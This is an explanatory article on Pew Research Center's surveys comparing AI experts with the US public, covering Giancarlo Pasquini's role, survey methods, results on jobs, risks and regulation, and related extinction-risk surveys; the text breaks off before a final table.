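# Giancarlo Pasquini and the Pew surveys comparing AI experts with the US public

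## Who is Giancarlo Pasquini, and how did Pew survey AI experts and the public?

Giancarlo Pasquini is a survey researcher who studied public attitudes to science and technology at Pew Research Center, a US polling and social research organisation, until 2026. In April 2025, he and four co-authors published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). The report compares the answers that 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts working in artificial intelligence (AI) gave in 2024, and draws on longer interviews with 30 of the experts. The two groups differed widely on many questions. For example, 56% of the experts expected AI to affect the country for the better over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

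Pew calls itself a nonpartisan "fact tank" and takes no policy positions. Its owner and main funder is a foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts. The percentages in the 2025 report reflect the answers of the people Pew surveyed, not the views of Pew or Pasquini.

### Pasquini's work at Pew

Pasquini was a research associate by July 2022, when Pew Research Center (2022) listed him on the team behind a report on climate policy. He still had that title on 7 April 2026, according to the *Acknowledgments* by Pasquini and Stocking (2026) to a report on health information. He had left the post by 25 August, when his byline on *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* by Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) read "Former Research Associate". Pew used the same title in the *Acknowledgments* of 29 October 2026 to a later healthcare report.

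Pew names Giancarlo Pasquini as one of five "primary researchers" on the 2025 report, along with Colleen McClain, Brian Kennedy, Jeffrey Gottfried and Monica Anderson. Another 13 people made up the wider research team. Pew does not state who did which part, so no particular question or finding can be credited to Pasquini. Neither he nor any other author gives a personal opinion about AI in the report.

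Much of his other work on AI concerns medicine. For the most recent report, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, published in October 2026, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini surveyed 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. They found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI helping to diagnose and treat them, and 30% were comfortable. When asked about health outcomes for patients, 37% expected AI to make them better, 36% expected it to make them worse and 26% expected little difference. Among people under 30, the share who expected worse outcomes rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. But among people aged 65 and over, 42% expected better outcomes, up 8 points from 2022.

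The 2022 figures come from an earlier Pew report that Pasquini also co-wrote, *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (Tyson, Pasquini and colleagues, 2023). Pew surveyed 11,004 adults between 12 and 18 December 2022, according to Advisory Board (2023), a healthcare research company. The South African news site IT-Online reported that 60% were uncomfortable and 39% comfortable, and that 38% expected better outcomes and 33% worse.

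The nine-point fall in comfort between the 2022 and 2026 surveys, with no change in discomfort, is probably an effect of the questionnaire. The two answers add up to 99% in 2022 but only 90% in 2026, which suggests that only the later question let people answer "not sure". The question about health outcomes is easier to compare, because its three answers account for nearly everyone in 2026, and the public's answers to it overall hardly changed.

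Three other publications from 2026 focus more narrowly on AI and health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one health reason. In the article on transparency, Yam and colleagues found that 72% think it is extremely or very important for a doctor to tell them about any use of AI in their care. Pasquini was also first author of the April report, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 5,111 adults in October 2025. In that survey, 22% got health information from AI chatbots, according to Salud America!'s summary, *Where Do Americans Get Their Health Information?*.

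### The survey of the public

All of these surveys, and the public half of the 2025 report, rely on the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults who have agreed to answer Pew's questions regularly. People cannot sign themselves up. Since 2018, Pew has recruited members by mailing a letter and a small payment to households chosen at random from the US Postal Service's address list, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Pew invites the adult with the next birthday in each household, so that the person who opens the letter doesn't choose who joins. Before 2018, Pew recruited members by dialling random telephone numbers.

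Pew selected 5,961 panel members for the AI survey. It took every Hispanic man, non-Hispanic Black man and non-Hispanic Asian adult on the panel to get more precise figures for these smaller groups, and sampled the remaining members so that each group came close to its share of the population. SSRS, the survey company that did the fieldwork, offered those selected between $5 and $15, depending on how hard their part of the population is to reach. Between 12 and 18 August 2024, 5,410 members completed the survey in English or Spanish, 5,195 online and 215 by telephone. Pew threw out five other interviews after checking for people who skipped a great many questions or always picked the first or last answer.

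The response rate is the share of eligible people in a sample who complete the survey, and 5,410 out of 5,961 is 91%. The figure is less impressive than it looks, since everyone in the sample had already said yes to Pew more than once. A cumulative response rate also counts the people who dropped out along the way. McClain and colleagues give a figure for each stage:

- 11% of the people Pew approached answered the recruitment survey
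- 73% of those whom Pew then invited to join the panel agreed
- 40% of those who agreed were still active members in August 2024
- 91% of the active members in the sample completed the AI survey.

Multiplying the four rates gives 0.11 × 0.73 × 0.40 × 0.91 ≈ 0.029, or 3%. Of every 1,000 people at the start, about 110 answered the first survey, 80 joined, 32 were still active when the AI survey began, and 29 completed it.

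A group that small could easily differ from the other 971. Pew addresses this by weighting, or adjusting how much each answer counts so that the sample matches the known make-up of the population. For example, adults under 30 were 14% of respondents (763 of 5,410) but are about a fifth of US adults, so weighting on age alone would count each of them roughly 1.4 times. Pew weights on many traits together. It starts from each member's chance of having entered the panel, corrects for people who refused or left, and then adjusts the weights again for the completed interviews. It also trims the most extreme weights, at about the 1st and 99th percentiles, so that a few people can't dominate a result.

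The benchmarks for age, sex, education, race and region come from the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. Other benchmarks cover voter registration, party, religion, volunteering and how often people use the internet. Internet use is useful here because most of the panel answers online, and heavy internet users may well think differently about AI.

Weighting can correct only for traits that Pew has measured and can check against an outside figure. A woman who answers the survey stands in for women of the same age, education, race, region and party who don't. If people who ignore pollsters are more suspicious of AI than otherwise similar people who answer, the published result will understate that suspicion, and Pew can't detect this from the answers it has. A low response rate doesn't prove that this bias exists, but it does mean that almost the whole estimate depends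 on respondents resembling the nonrespondents within each group.

### The survey of AI experts

No register of AI experts exists, so Pew had to build a list. It defined AI experts as people living in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who were authors or presenters at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. Advisers from the Aspen Institute, the Brookings Institution and the research institute SRI International commented on the design.

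Pew deliberately chose a mix of conferences. NeurIPS and AAAI are large academic meetings with a technical programme, and FAccT is about the fairness and accountability of computer systems. Pew also included trade events such as the AI Summit New York, and meetings on AI in government, finance and healthcare. A doctoral student with one co-authored paper, the head of a laboratory and a company executive who had given a talk all qualified on the same terms, but an engineer who builds AI systems without publishing or speaking at conferences did not qualify.

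Pew's researchers took the names from published proceedings, or from speaker lists where a conference had no proceedings. They removed people whose employer or email address placed them abroad, and looked up doubtful cases on LinkedIn and personal websites. This left 8,377 names. With the help of an email finder service, they obtained addresses for 7,933 of them (94.7%) and put them all in the sample.

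Pew first invited 200 AI experts on 14 August 2024 and 400 more the next day, but very few completed the questionnaire. It stopped, waited for the autumn term to begin in the hope that academics would be easier to reach, and rewrote the invitation. On 20 September it tested the survey with another 400 invitations, offering a $25 gift card to a random half of the recipients. Because the split was random, Pew could attribute any clear difference in completion to the gift card. It also offered the card in the full launch on 3 October, and sent three reminders before the survey closed on 31 October. Most of the experts therefore probably answered about two months after the public did.

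Of the 8,377 people in the expert sample, 1,013 completed the survey, 41 refused or broke off, and 6,850 never logged on. Pew never found addresses for another 444. The remaining 29 were ineligible because they did not live in the United States, did not work on anything related to AI, or would not answer the two opening questions that checked this. Pew excludes the 29 from the response rate but includes the 444, since they may have been eligible. The rate is therefore 1,013 ÷ (8,377 − 29), or 12%. Excluding the 444 as well would raise it only to 12.8%.

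That is higher than the public's cumulative 3%, but it does not make the expert sample more reliable. Weighting adjusts a sample to match known figures for the population, such as official statistics on the share of US adults who are women or have a degree. No comparable source gives the share of AI experts who are women, work in industry or study ethics, so Pew counted every expert's answer equally. If one kind of expert was more likely to respond, the results lean towards that group's views by an unknown amount. Kennedy, who explained the method in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* about the study, said the respondents do not represent the views of all AI experts.

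### What the margins of error cover

Pew gives a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points for the public and 3.1 points for the experts. The margin is the range within which chance in drawing a random sample would usually move a result, and "usually" here means 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people, in which a share *p* gives some answer, the formula is:

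margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The margin is widest when *p* is 50%, and pollsters normally quote that margin. With 1,013 people, it is 3.1 points. For an answer that 10% of the experts gave, it would be a little under 2 points.

With 5,410 people, the same formula gives a margin of error of 1.3 points, less than the 1.6 that Pew publishes for the public. Pew's figure is larger because the survey is weighted. When some answers count more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, so the weighted survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,750.

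Smaller groups have wider margins of error. Of the experts McClain and colleagues surveyed, 74% were men (about 750 people) and 21% were women (about 213). Assuming a simple random sample, the margins of error are about 3.6 points for men and 6.7 points for women, and their results need to differ by nearly 8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

For the experts, however, the assumption does not strictly hold, because Pew tried to reach everyone on its list rather than drawing a random sample, and the 1,013 are those who chose to reply. The main risk is that they differ from those who didn't reply, and the 3.1-point margin does not account for this. If 50% of the 1,013 agreed with a statement but only 40% of the other 7,335 would have, the figure for the full list would be 0.12 × 50 + 0.88 × 40, or about 41%. The survey would be 9 points too high, about three times the published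 margin. The 50% and 40% are invented, and the true difference could be larger, smaller or zero.

The same arithmetic helps in judging the real results. A difference of a few points between the experts and the public is too small to rely on. The gap over AI's effect on the country is 39 points, with 56% of the experts who replied optimistic. For nonresponse to explain the whole gap, only about 12% of the experts who did not reply could have been optimistic. A split that large is hard to believe among people on the same list of conference speakers and authors, though a smaller one could still have widened the gap by several points.

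### The 30 interviews

Because a questionnaire gives people little room to explain their answers, Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts between 18 October and 26 November 2024, with SSRS helping to arrange the interviews. At the end of the expert survey, about 577 people (57%) said they were willing to talk further. From these, Pew chose roughly equal numbers of men and women and of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts, from a mix of job sectors. The 30 included 15 men, 14 women and one person who described their gender in another way. Eight were White, eight Asian, seven Black and seven Hispanic.

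Four professional moderators held the interviews over Zoom. Each interview lasted about half an hour, and every interviewee received a $100 gift card. Pew matched experts with moderators of the same race or ethnicity. All four moderators used the same guide, which covered AI's effect on society, representation among the people who design it, bias, and regulation.

Four Pew researchers then read the transcripts, listened to the recordings and drew up a coding scheme, a set of labels for the themes that came up. To check that they understood the labels in the same way, they each coded the same transcript alone, then compared their results and adjusted the scheme. This check covered only one of the 30 interviews. They divided the remaining transcripts among themselves and used the finished codes to find common themes and choose quotations for the report.

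The interviews give examples of the reasoning that can lie behind an answer, but they cannot show how common a view is. Pew chose the 30 interviewees for variety, so the group is quite unlike the survey sample. Seven of the 30 are Black experts, compared with only 2% of the 1,013 survey respondents. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 points. Pew edited the quotations lightly for grammar and did not check their factual claims.

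## What do experts and the public expect AI to do to jobs and the country?

In 2024, the shares of AI experts and the public who said AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years differed by 39 percentage points. McClain and colleagues also let people choose a negative impact, an equal mix of positive and negative, or "not sure".

| Expected impact on the US | AI experts (%) | Public (%) |
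| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 56 | 17 |
| Equally positive and negative | 23 | 33 |
| Negative | 15 | 35 |
| Not sure | 6 | 16 |

About half of the public (49%) expected an equal mix of positive and negative effects or were unsure, while 35% expected a negative impact and few expected a positive one. Experts and the public differed by 20 points on negative answers, about half the gap on positive ones. Experts were also more likely to choose "very positive" (25%, compared with 4% of the public).

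Pew found a similar gap when it asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned. In both groups, 38% were equally excited and concerned.

Most of the experts (76%) also thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Another 43% of the public expected more harm than benefit, and 33% were unsure.

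The answer options probably explain why Americans seem more fearful for themselves than for the country in these figures, because the personal question did not offer "an equal mix". Pew offered that option for both questions in February 2026, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 31% expected a negative impact on themselves and 40% on society.

The experts were more hopeful about some areas than others. In 2024, 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected AI to improve medical care, the area where the public was most hopeful. For schools, the figures were 61% and 24%. Far fewer expected AI to be good for news (18% of experts and 10% of the public) or elections (11% and 9%).

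### Working life, the number of jobs and worry about job loss

Three of Pew's 2024 questions about work sound alike but measure different things. When Pew asked about AI's effect on how people do their jobs, 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected it to be positive. A bookkeeper who expects AI to take over the dull parts of her work might answer "positive" even if she also expects firms to employ fewer bookkeepers.

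Among experts, 39% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over 20 years, compared with 64% of the public. About half of the experts expected either little difference (33%) or more jobs (19%), while only 19% of the public gave either of those answers.

Pew also asked how concerned people were about AI leading to job loss. Among experts, 25% were extremely or very concerned, compared with 56% of the public. Another 40% of experts were not too concerned or not at all concerned, compared with 13% of the public.

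Since 39% of the experts expected fewer jobs and only 25% were highly concerned, at least 14% must have expected a loss without being highly concerned. They may have thought the loss would be small or slow, or that the benefits would outweigh it. One expert Pew interviewed, who spends much of the working day writing software, was excited about AI automating more of it even though "that's in competition with my job".

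Experts were also more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on the economy as a whole (69% compared with 21%). The gap was wider on productivity, with 74% of experts and 17% of the public thinking it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive. Another 45% of the public thought this unlikely.

The public's answer on productivity seems at odds with its forecast of fewer jobs, since economists would say that a firm making the same amount with fewer workers has become more productive. But Pew asked whether AI would "make humans more productive", and many people may have taken this to mean that they would get more done themselves, rather than that employers would need fewer staff.

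### Which occupations did people expect to shrink?

Pew also asked about ten occupations. It asked a random half of the respondents about each one, so each figure in the table comes from about 2,700 members of the public or about 500 experts.

| Occupation | Fewer jobs: public (%) | Fewer jobs: experts (%) | More jobs: public (%) | More jobs: experts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cashiers | 73 | 73 | 2 | 3 |
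| Factory workers | 67 | 60 | 4 | 9 |
| Journalists | 59 | 60 | 5 | 6 |
| Software engineers | 48 | 50 | 24 | 27 |
| Musicians | 45 | 35 | 5 | 9 |
| Teachers | 43 | 31 | 5 | 12 |
| Truck drivers | 33 | 62 | 5 | 6 |
| Mental health therapists | 29 | 27 | 12 | 27 |
| Medical doctors | 28 | 18 | 7 | 13 |
| Lawyers | 23 | 38 | 10 | 13 |

With half-samples of this size, chance could produce a difference of up to about five points between the groups. The two groups therefore forecast similar job losses for cashiers, journalists, software engineers and therapists. The public was more pessimistic about factory workers, musicians, teachers and doctors, and the experts about lawyers and truck drivers.

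The gap between experts and the public was by far the largest for truck drivers, at 29 points. Among the public, 42% thought AI would make little difference to the number of truck drivers and 21% were unsure, so most did not expect growth. Both groups were divided on software engineers. Half of the experts expected fewer of them, but 27% expected more, a share matched only for therapists.

For five of the ten occupations Pew listed, at least half of the experts expected fewer jobs, but only 39% expected fewer jobs in the country overall. These forecasts are compatible because new jobs in one occupation can offset losses in another. Suppose that AI removes 300,000 cashier jobs and 100,000 factory jobs, while employers create 400,000 jobs in care homes, construction and new kinds of work. Someone who expects this should answer "fewer" for cashiers and factory workers, and "will not make much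 difference" for the country. Pew's list also covers only a small part of the labour market, and "fewer" could mean a loss of 2% of the jobs or 90%.

Averaged over the ten occupations, about 45% of both the experts and the public expected fewer jobs. But when Pew asked about the whole country, the share expecting a loss was 25 percentage points higher among the public than among the experts. Different views of these ten occupations can't explain that gap. Most likely, the experts were more confident that new jobs would appear elsewhere, or the public had other threatened occupations in mind.

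Some experts did not share that optimism. One interviewee reached the same conclusion as the public, thinking that AI was creating perhaps 10 jobs for every 1,000 it took away and that truck drivers would be gone in 10 or 20 years. The numbers were guesses meant to illustrate the point.

### Could AI do the work better than people?

Part of the disagreement over truck drivers probably comes from different views of what AI could already do. In 2024, 51% of experts thought the AI of the time would drive a passenger better than a professional driver. Only 19% of the public agreed, while 37% thought it would be worse and 23% were unsure.

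More experts (41%) than members of the public (26%) thought AI would do better at medical diagnosis than the people whose job it is. Similar shares of experts thought it would do better at customer service (42%) and deciding who gets a loan (41%), compared with 19% of the public for each. The share who thought it would write a better news story was 33% among experts and 19% among the public. Few people in either group preferred AI for hiring, parole decisions or songwriting.

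People who think AI is better at a task do not necessarily expect it to replace the worker. Although 41% of experts thought AI would make better diagnoses, only 18% expected fewer doctors, and 63% expected little difference. Doctors also examine patients, operate and explain choices, so diagnosis takes up much less of their day than driving does of a truck driver's.

Companies have reported in their own studies that AI does better than people at both tasks. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has reported far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have, and Microsoft AI has reported that its diagnostic system did better than physicians on difficult simulated cases. These results do not settle who was right in 2024, because Pew asked about the AI of that time.

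They also don't show how many people will lose their jobs. Waymo's record comes from taxis, while many truck drivers work mainly on long-distance routes. Experts still disagreed in 2026 about AI's effect on employment in general. McClain and Park (2026) noted in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that many warned AI threatens jobs while others argued that it creates them. The optimists they linked to included Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo.

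### How has public opinion changed?

Pew has asked the public about excitement and concern about AI every year since 2021. The table combines national results from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) with McClain and Park's figures by age. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns give the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Survey | More excited | Equally both | More concerned | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
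| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nov 2021 | 18 | 45 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| Dec 2022 | 15 | 46 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | 10 | 36 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| Aug 2024 | 11 | 38 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| Jun 2025 | 10 | 38 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| Jun 2026 | 9 | 37 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The 2021 question was slightly different because it began with a short definition of AI and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) describes American attitudes that year, and Pasquini was on the primary research team.

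Nearly all of the national rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%. The share has hardly changed since. The rise followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which may be the reason, but the question did not ask people why they felt that way.

The average stayed steady because large changes cancelled out. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The younger group was much less concerned than the older one in 2023 but more concerned by 2026.

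Young adults have also become more pessimistic about jobs. In June 2026, Pew repeated its 2024 question about the number of jobs, with the same wording. Nationally, the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%, while the share expecting more stayed at 5%. The share expecting fewer rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. Among those aged 65 and over, it rose from 58% to 63%.

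Many people outside the US share this expectation. In a survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to cause job loss than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

The change in the public's general outlook is harder to measure because the wording of the question changed. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive impact on "society" over the next 20 years, 40% a negative one and 31% an equal mix, while 13% were unsure. The negative share was 35% in 2024, when the question was about AI's impact on "the U.S." A person could expect AI to make the country richer and still think it bad for society, so the new wording may account for some or all of the five-point rise.

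The change in wording is less likely to explain the shift among young adults. The share of under-30s expecting a negative impact rose from 31% in 2024 to 48% in 2026. Older adults saw the same change in wording, but the negative share rose by only four points among people aged 30 to 49 and those 65 and over, and fell by two points among those aged 50 to 64.

Unfamiliarity with AI does not seem to explain why the public is more pessimistic than the experts. In 2024, 98% of the experts had used a chatbot, compared with 33% of the public. By February 2026, 49% of the public said they used one, but the public had not become more optimistic. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and to expect AI to have a negative impact on society. People who had heard a lot about AI were more often positive than those who had heard a little (20% compared with 13%), but about as many were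 negative (39% and 41%).

Income made a clearer difference. Among upper-income adults, 34% expected AI to have a positive impact on them personally and 24% expected a negative one. Among lower-income adults, 17% expected a positive impact and 32% a negative one. People may be judging AI partly by whether they expect to gain from it, and the experts, whose careers are in AI, have more reason than most to expect that. But the 2025 and 2026 surveys covered only the public, so they don't show whether the experts have become more worried too.

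## Which risks worry each group, and whom do they trust to control AI?

The experts and the public differed more about job loss than about any other risk Pew asked about in 2024. McClain and colleagues asked how concerned people were about seven possible problems with AI, and the two groups' levels of concern were fairly close on most of them. The table gives the share of each group who were highly concerned, meaning they answered "extremely concerned" or "very concerned".

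| Concern | Public (%) | Experts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of AI to impersonate people | 78 | 65 |
| Misuse of personal information by AI | 70 | 60 |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66 | 70 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58 | 52 |
| Less connection between people | 57 | 37 |
| Job loss | 56 | 25 |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 55 | 55 |

The two groups were equally concerned about bias, and the four-point difference on inaccurate information is barely larger than chance could produce. Excluding job loss and human connection, the public was on average only five points more concerned than the experts. The experts' level of concern also varied more across the seven problems, from 25% to 70%, compared with 55% to 78% for the public.

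The two groups probably agree partly because people could already see several of these problems in 2024. Chatbots gave false answers, and fraudsters used AI to copy voices and faces. Predictions about work and friendship depend more on how people and employers will respond to AI over many years, which leaves more room for optimism. One expert told Pew's interviewers that misinformation had always been a problem with technology, but AI made it possible "at a way larger scale".

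Pew did not define bias, so people who were equally concerned about it may have had different things in mind. One person might have thought of a program that unfairly rejects Black loan applicants, and another of a chatbot with political opinions.

A person's concern also depends on how likely a problem seems and how bad it would be. When Pew asked about AI's effect on personal relationships over the next 20 years, 43% of the experts and 47% of the public expected it to be negative. That 4-point gap is much smaller than the 20-point gap in concern about human connection. But 19% of the public expected a *very* negative effect, compared with 9% of the experts, so the experts may have been less concerned because they expected milder harm.

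Experts were more pessimistic than the public about elections, with 61% expecting AI to have a negative effect over 20 years, compared with 50% of the public. For the news people get, 56% of experts and 51% of the public expected a negative effect. Much of the difference comes from people who had no firm view. On elections, 23% of the public answered "not sure", compared with 9% of experts. Among those who gave a view, about two-thirds of each group expected harm to elections, and about six in ten expected harm to news.

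The public was still worried about personal data in February 2026, when Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected it to become more secure. These worries may also keep some people from using chatbots. Among adults who did not use them, 54% cited concern about their personal information as a major reason, and 45% cited distrust of chatbots' accuracy. The most common major reason was a lack of interest (60%).

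### "Major harm" and AI that can "think on its own"

Two of Pew's 2024 questions come closest to the debate about whether very advanced AI could endanger humanity. Pew asked how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" and to "think on its own" within 20 years.

| Question and group | Extremely or very likely (%) | Somewhat likely (%) | Not too or not at all likely (%) | Not sure (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
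| Major harm: public | 35 | 32 | 18 | 14 |
| Major harm: experts | 20 | 30 | 46 | 4 |
| Think on its own: public | 40 | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| Think on its own: experts | 25 | 22 | 48 | 5 |

The public was more likely than the experts to expect both. Pew's headline figures leave out the people who answered "somewhat likely". Among the experts, 20% thought major harm extremely or very likely, but half thought it at least somewhat likely, as did 67% of the public.

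Pew did not define "major harm". A respondent could have been thinking of a wave of fraud, mass unemployment, a failed power grid or human extinction. Neither question mentioned extinction or people losing control of AI, so the 35% is not the share of Americans who expect either.

"Think on its own" is just as open to interpretation. Some people may have taken it to mean consciousness, and others a program that sets its own goals or solves problems without detailed instructions. An expert could expect extremely capable AI by 2044 and still answer "not at all likely" because they don't believe a computer can be conscious. AI also doesn't have to think on its own to do major harm, since people can misuse it or rely on it when it is wrong.

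### Surveys that asked about extinction or mass deaths

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked about extinction directly. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, about a year before Pew's expert survey. The researchers came from many countries, and all had published in at least one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Two of the six, NeurIPS and AAAI, were also on Pew's list.

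Each researcher received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means that people survive but lose control over their future.

| Cause and period | Researchers | Median answer (%) | Mean answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5 | 16.2 |
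| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10 | 19.4 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5 | 14.4 |

The means are much higher than the medians because some researchers gave very large figures. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more.

These are rough guesses. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the researchers asked about control gave higher answers, which suggests that the wording influenced them. Grace and colleagues also point out that their respondents are experts in AI, with no known special skill at forecasting.

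Only 15% of those contacted took part, so people already worried about extinction may have been more likely to answer. Grace replied in *FAQ*, a later defence of the method, that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Committed campaigners are therefore unlikely to explain the result, though the people who ignored the invitation could differ in other ways.

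A self-selected group can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard University event a similar question. Their mean answer was 50.5% even before the event began.

The AI Impacts figures don't conflict with Pew's, because the median of 5% is a probability and Pew's 20% is a share of people. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance would not call it "very likely", but might well describe some lesser harm that way.

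The two surveys gave similar results when they asked about similar risks. False information was the top concern among Pew's experts and also in the AI Impacts survey, where 86% of researchers thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 73% thought the same about each of two risks that were not among Pew's seven listed concerns: AI helping dangerous groups to make weapons such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

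AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace was still preparing the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has more recent forecasts, from a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which would be far worse than any war or pandemic of the past century but well short of extinction.

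The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and at 2% if it progresses slowly. Rapid progress meant that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, while slow progress meant that it was still only a capable assistant. In the rapid case, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause at 15%.

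The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The experts gave this a 62% chance, and the public gave it 35%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave it 70%.

In Pew's survey, the public expected major harm more often than the experts did. The definition may account for part of the reversal. Fifty deaths over more than two decades is a low threshold, and Pew's experts may have had something much worse in mind when they called "major harm" unlikely. The institute also surveyed different experts nearly two years later, which may have contributed. The public's figure is 35% in both surveys, but this is a coincidence. Pew's figure is the share of people who thought harm extremely or very likely, while the institute's is the probability that the public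 gave.

### Who has control over AI in daily life?

Although they disagreed about AI's benefits, the experts and the public gave similar answers about control and regulation in 2024.

| View | Public (%) | Experts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 55 | 57 |
| Fear that regulation will not go far enough | 58 | 56 |
| Fear that regulation will go too far | 21 | 28 |
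| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62 | 53 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59 | 55 |

Nearly equal shares of experts and the public wanted more personal control over AI, but experts were twice as likely to be comfortable with the control they had (38% versus 19%). Among the public, 26% were unsure, compared with 4% of experts. Among people who gave a view, about three-quarters of the public wanted more control, compared with 60% of experts.

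More of the public (59%) than of the experts (46%) thought they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. While 79% of the experts thought people in the US interacted with AI at least several times a day, only 27% of the public said they did so themselves. Many people may not notice the AI they encounter, such as the software that chooses posts on social media.

People may find it hard to refuse AI even when they notice it. One expert Pew interviewed wondered whether a passenger could refuse a face scan at the airport and still make the flight.

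Although many experts wanted more control over AI, about half (51%) thought it would one day reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them. Only 13% of the public agreed, and 63% thought AI would never reach that point.

### What does the fear of too little regulation mean?

Pew asked whether people were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Majorities of both the experts and the public chose "not far enough". Pew's topline, the table of exact question wordings and answers, shows that 21% of the public and 16% of the experts were unsure. The text of the report swaps these two figures.

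Many people feared too little regulation and also doubted that the government could regulate well. Someone can consistently think that AI needs strict rules and that Congress is too slow or too poorly informed to write good ones. One university expert considered regulation very important but told Pew that, judging by congressional hearings, politicians "don't understand it at all".

Among the public, 58% feared too little regulation and 62% had little or no confidence in the government. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the public must have held both views. Among the experts, the minimum is 9%. The true overlap is probably much larger, but McClain and colleagues did not report it.

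The answers do not show support for any particular law. Pew asked only whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. It did not mention a specific rule, what it would cost or what "far enough" meant. Someone who wants a ban on fake videos of election candidates and someone who wants the government to license every large AI model could both have chosen "not far enough". A person who expected the government to get the balance about right had no fitting answer.

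One expert at a nonprofit wanted only limited regulation, so that the US would not fall behind its competitors, but thought having no guardrails at all was "wild". The survey question does not distinguish this view from a demand for much tougher rules.

Most people in both parties worried more about too little regulation of AI than too much (64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, counting people who lean towards each party). But Republicans were more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI (70% compared with 54%).

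### Trust in companies

The public trusted companies about as little as it trusted the government. Only 8% of the public had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 7% had that much confidence in the government to regulate it. The experts were slightly more trusting, at 16% and 13%.

Experts' views of companies depended strongly on where they worked. Of those at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private businesses. The survey included about 670 university experts and 210 company experts. With groups of that size, chance could produce a gap of seven or eight points, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 21. The two groups differed much less on the government, in which 56% of university experts and 48% of company experts had little or no confidence.

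Company experts may have more confidence because they see safeguards that outsiders do not, or because they are judging their own employers and colleagues. The survey can't separate these explanations. Still, about two in five of them lacked confidence in companies. One told Pew that companies had "a ton of responsibility" for AI but didn't give that responsibility enough weight when deciding what to build and how quickly to release it. University staff made up two-thirds of the expert sample, so the overall expert figure of 55% is closer to theirs.

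### Confidence after the 2024 election

Pew finished both surveys before the November 2024 presidential election, when Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president. Gottfried and colleagues asked the public the two questions about confidence again in February 2026, when Donald Trump, a Republican, was president. The table shows the share with little or no confidence.

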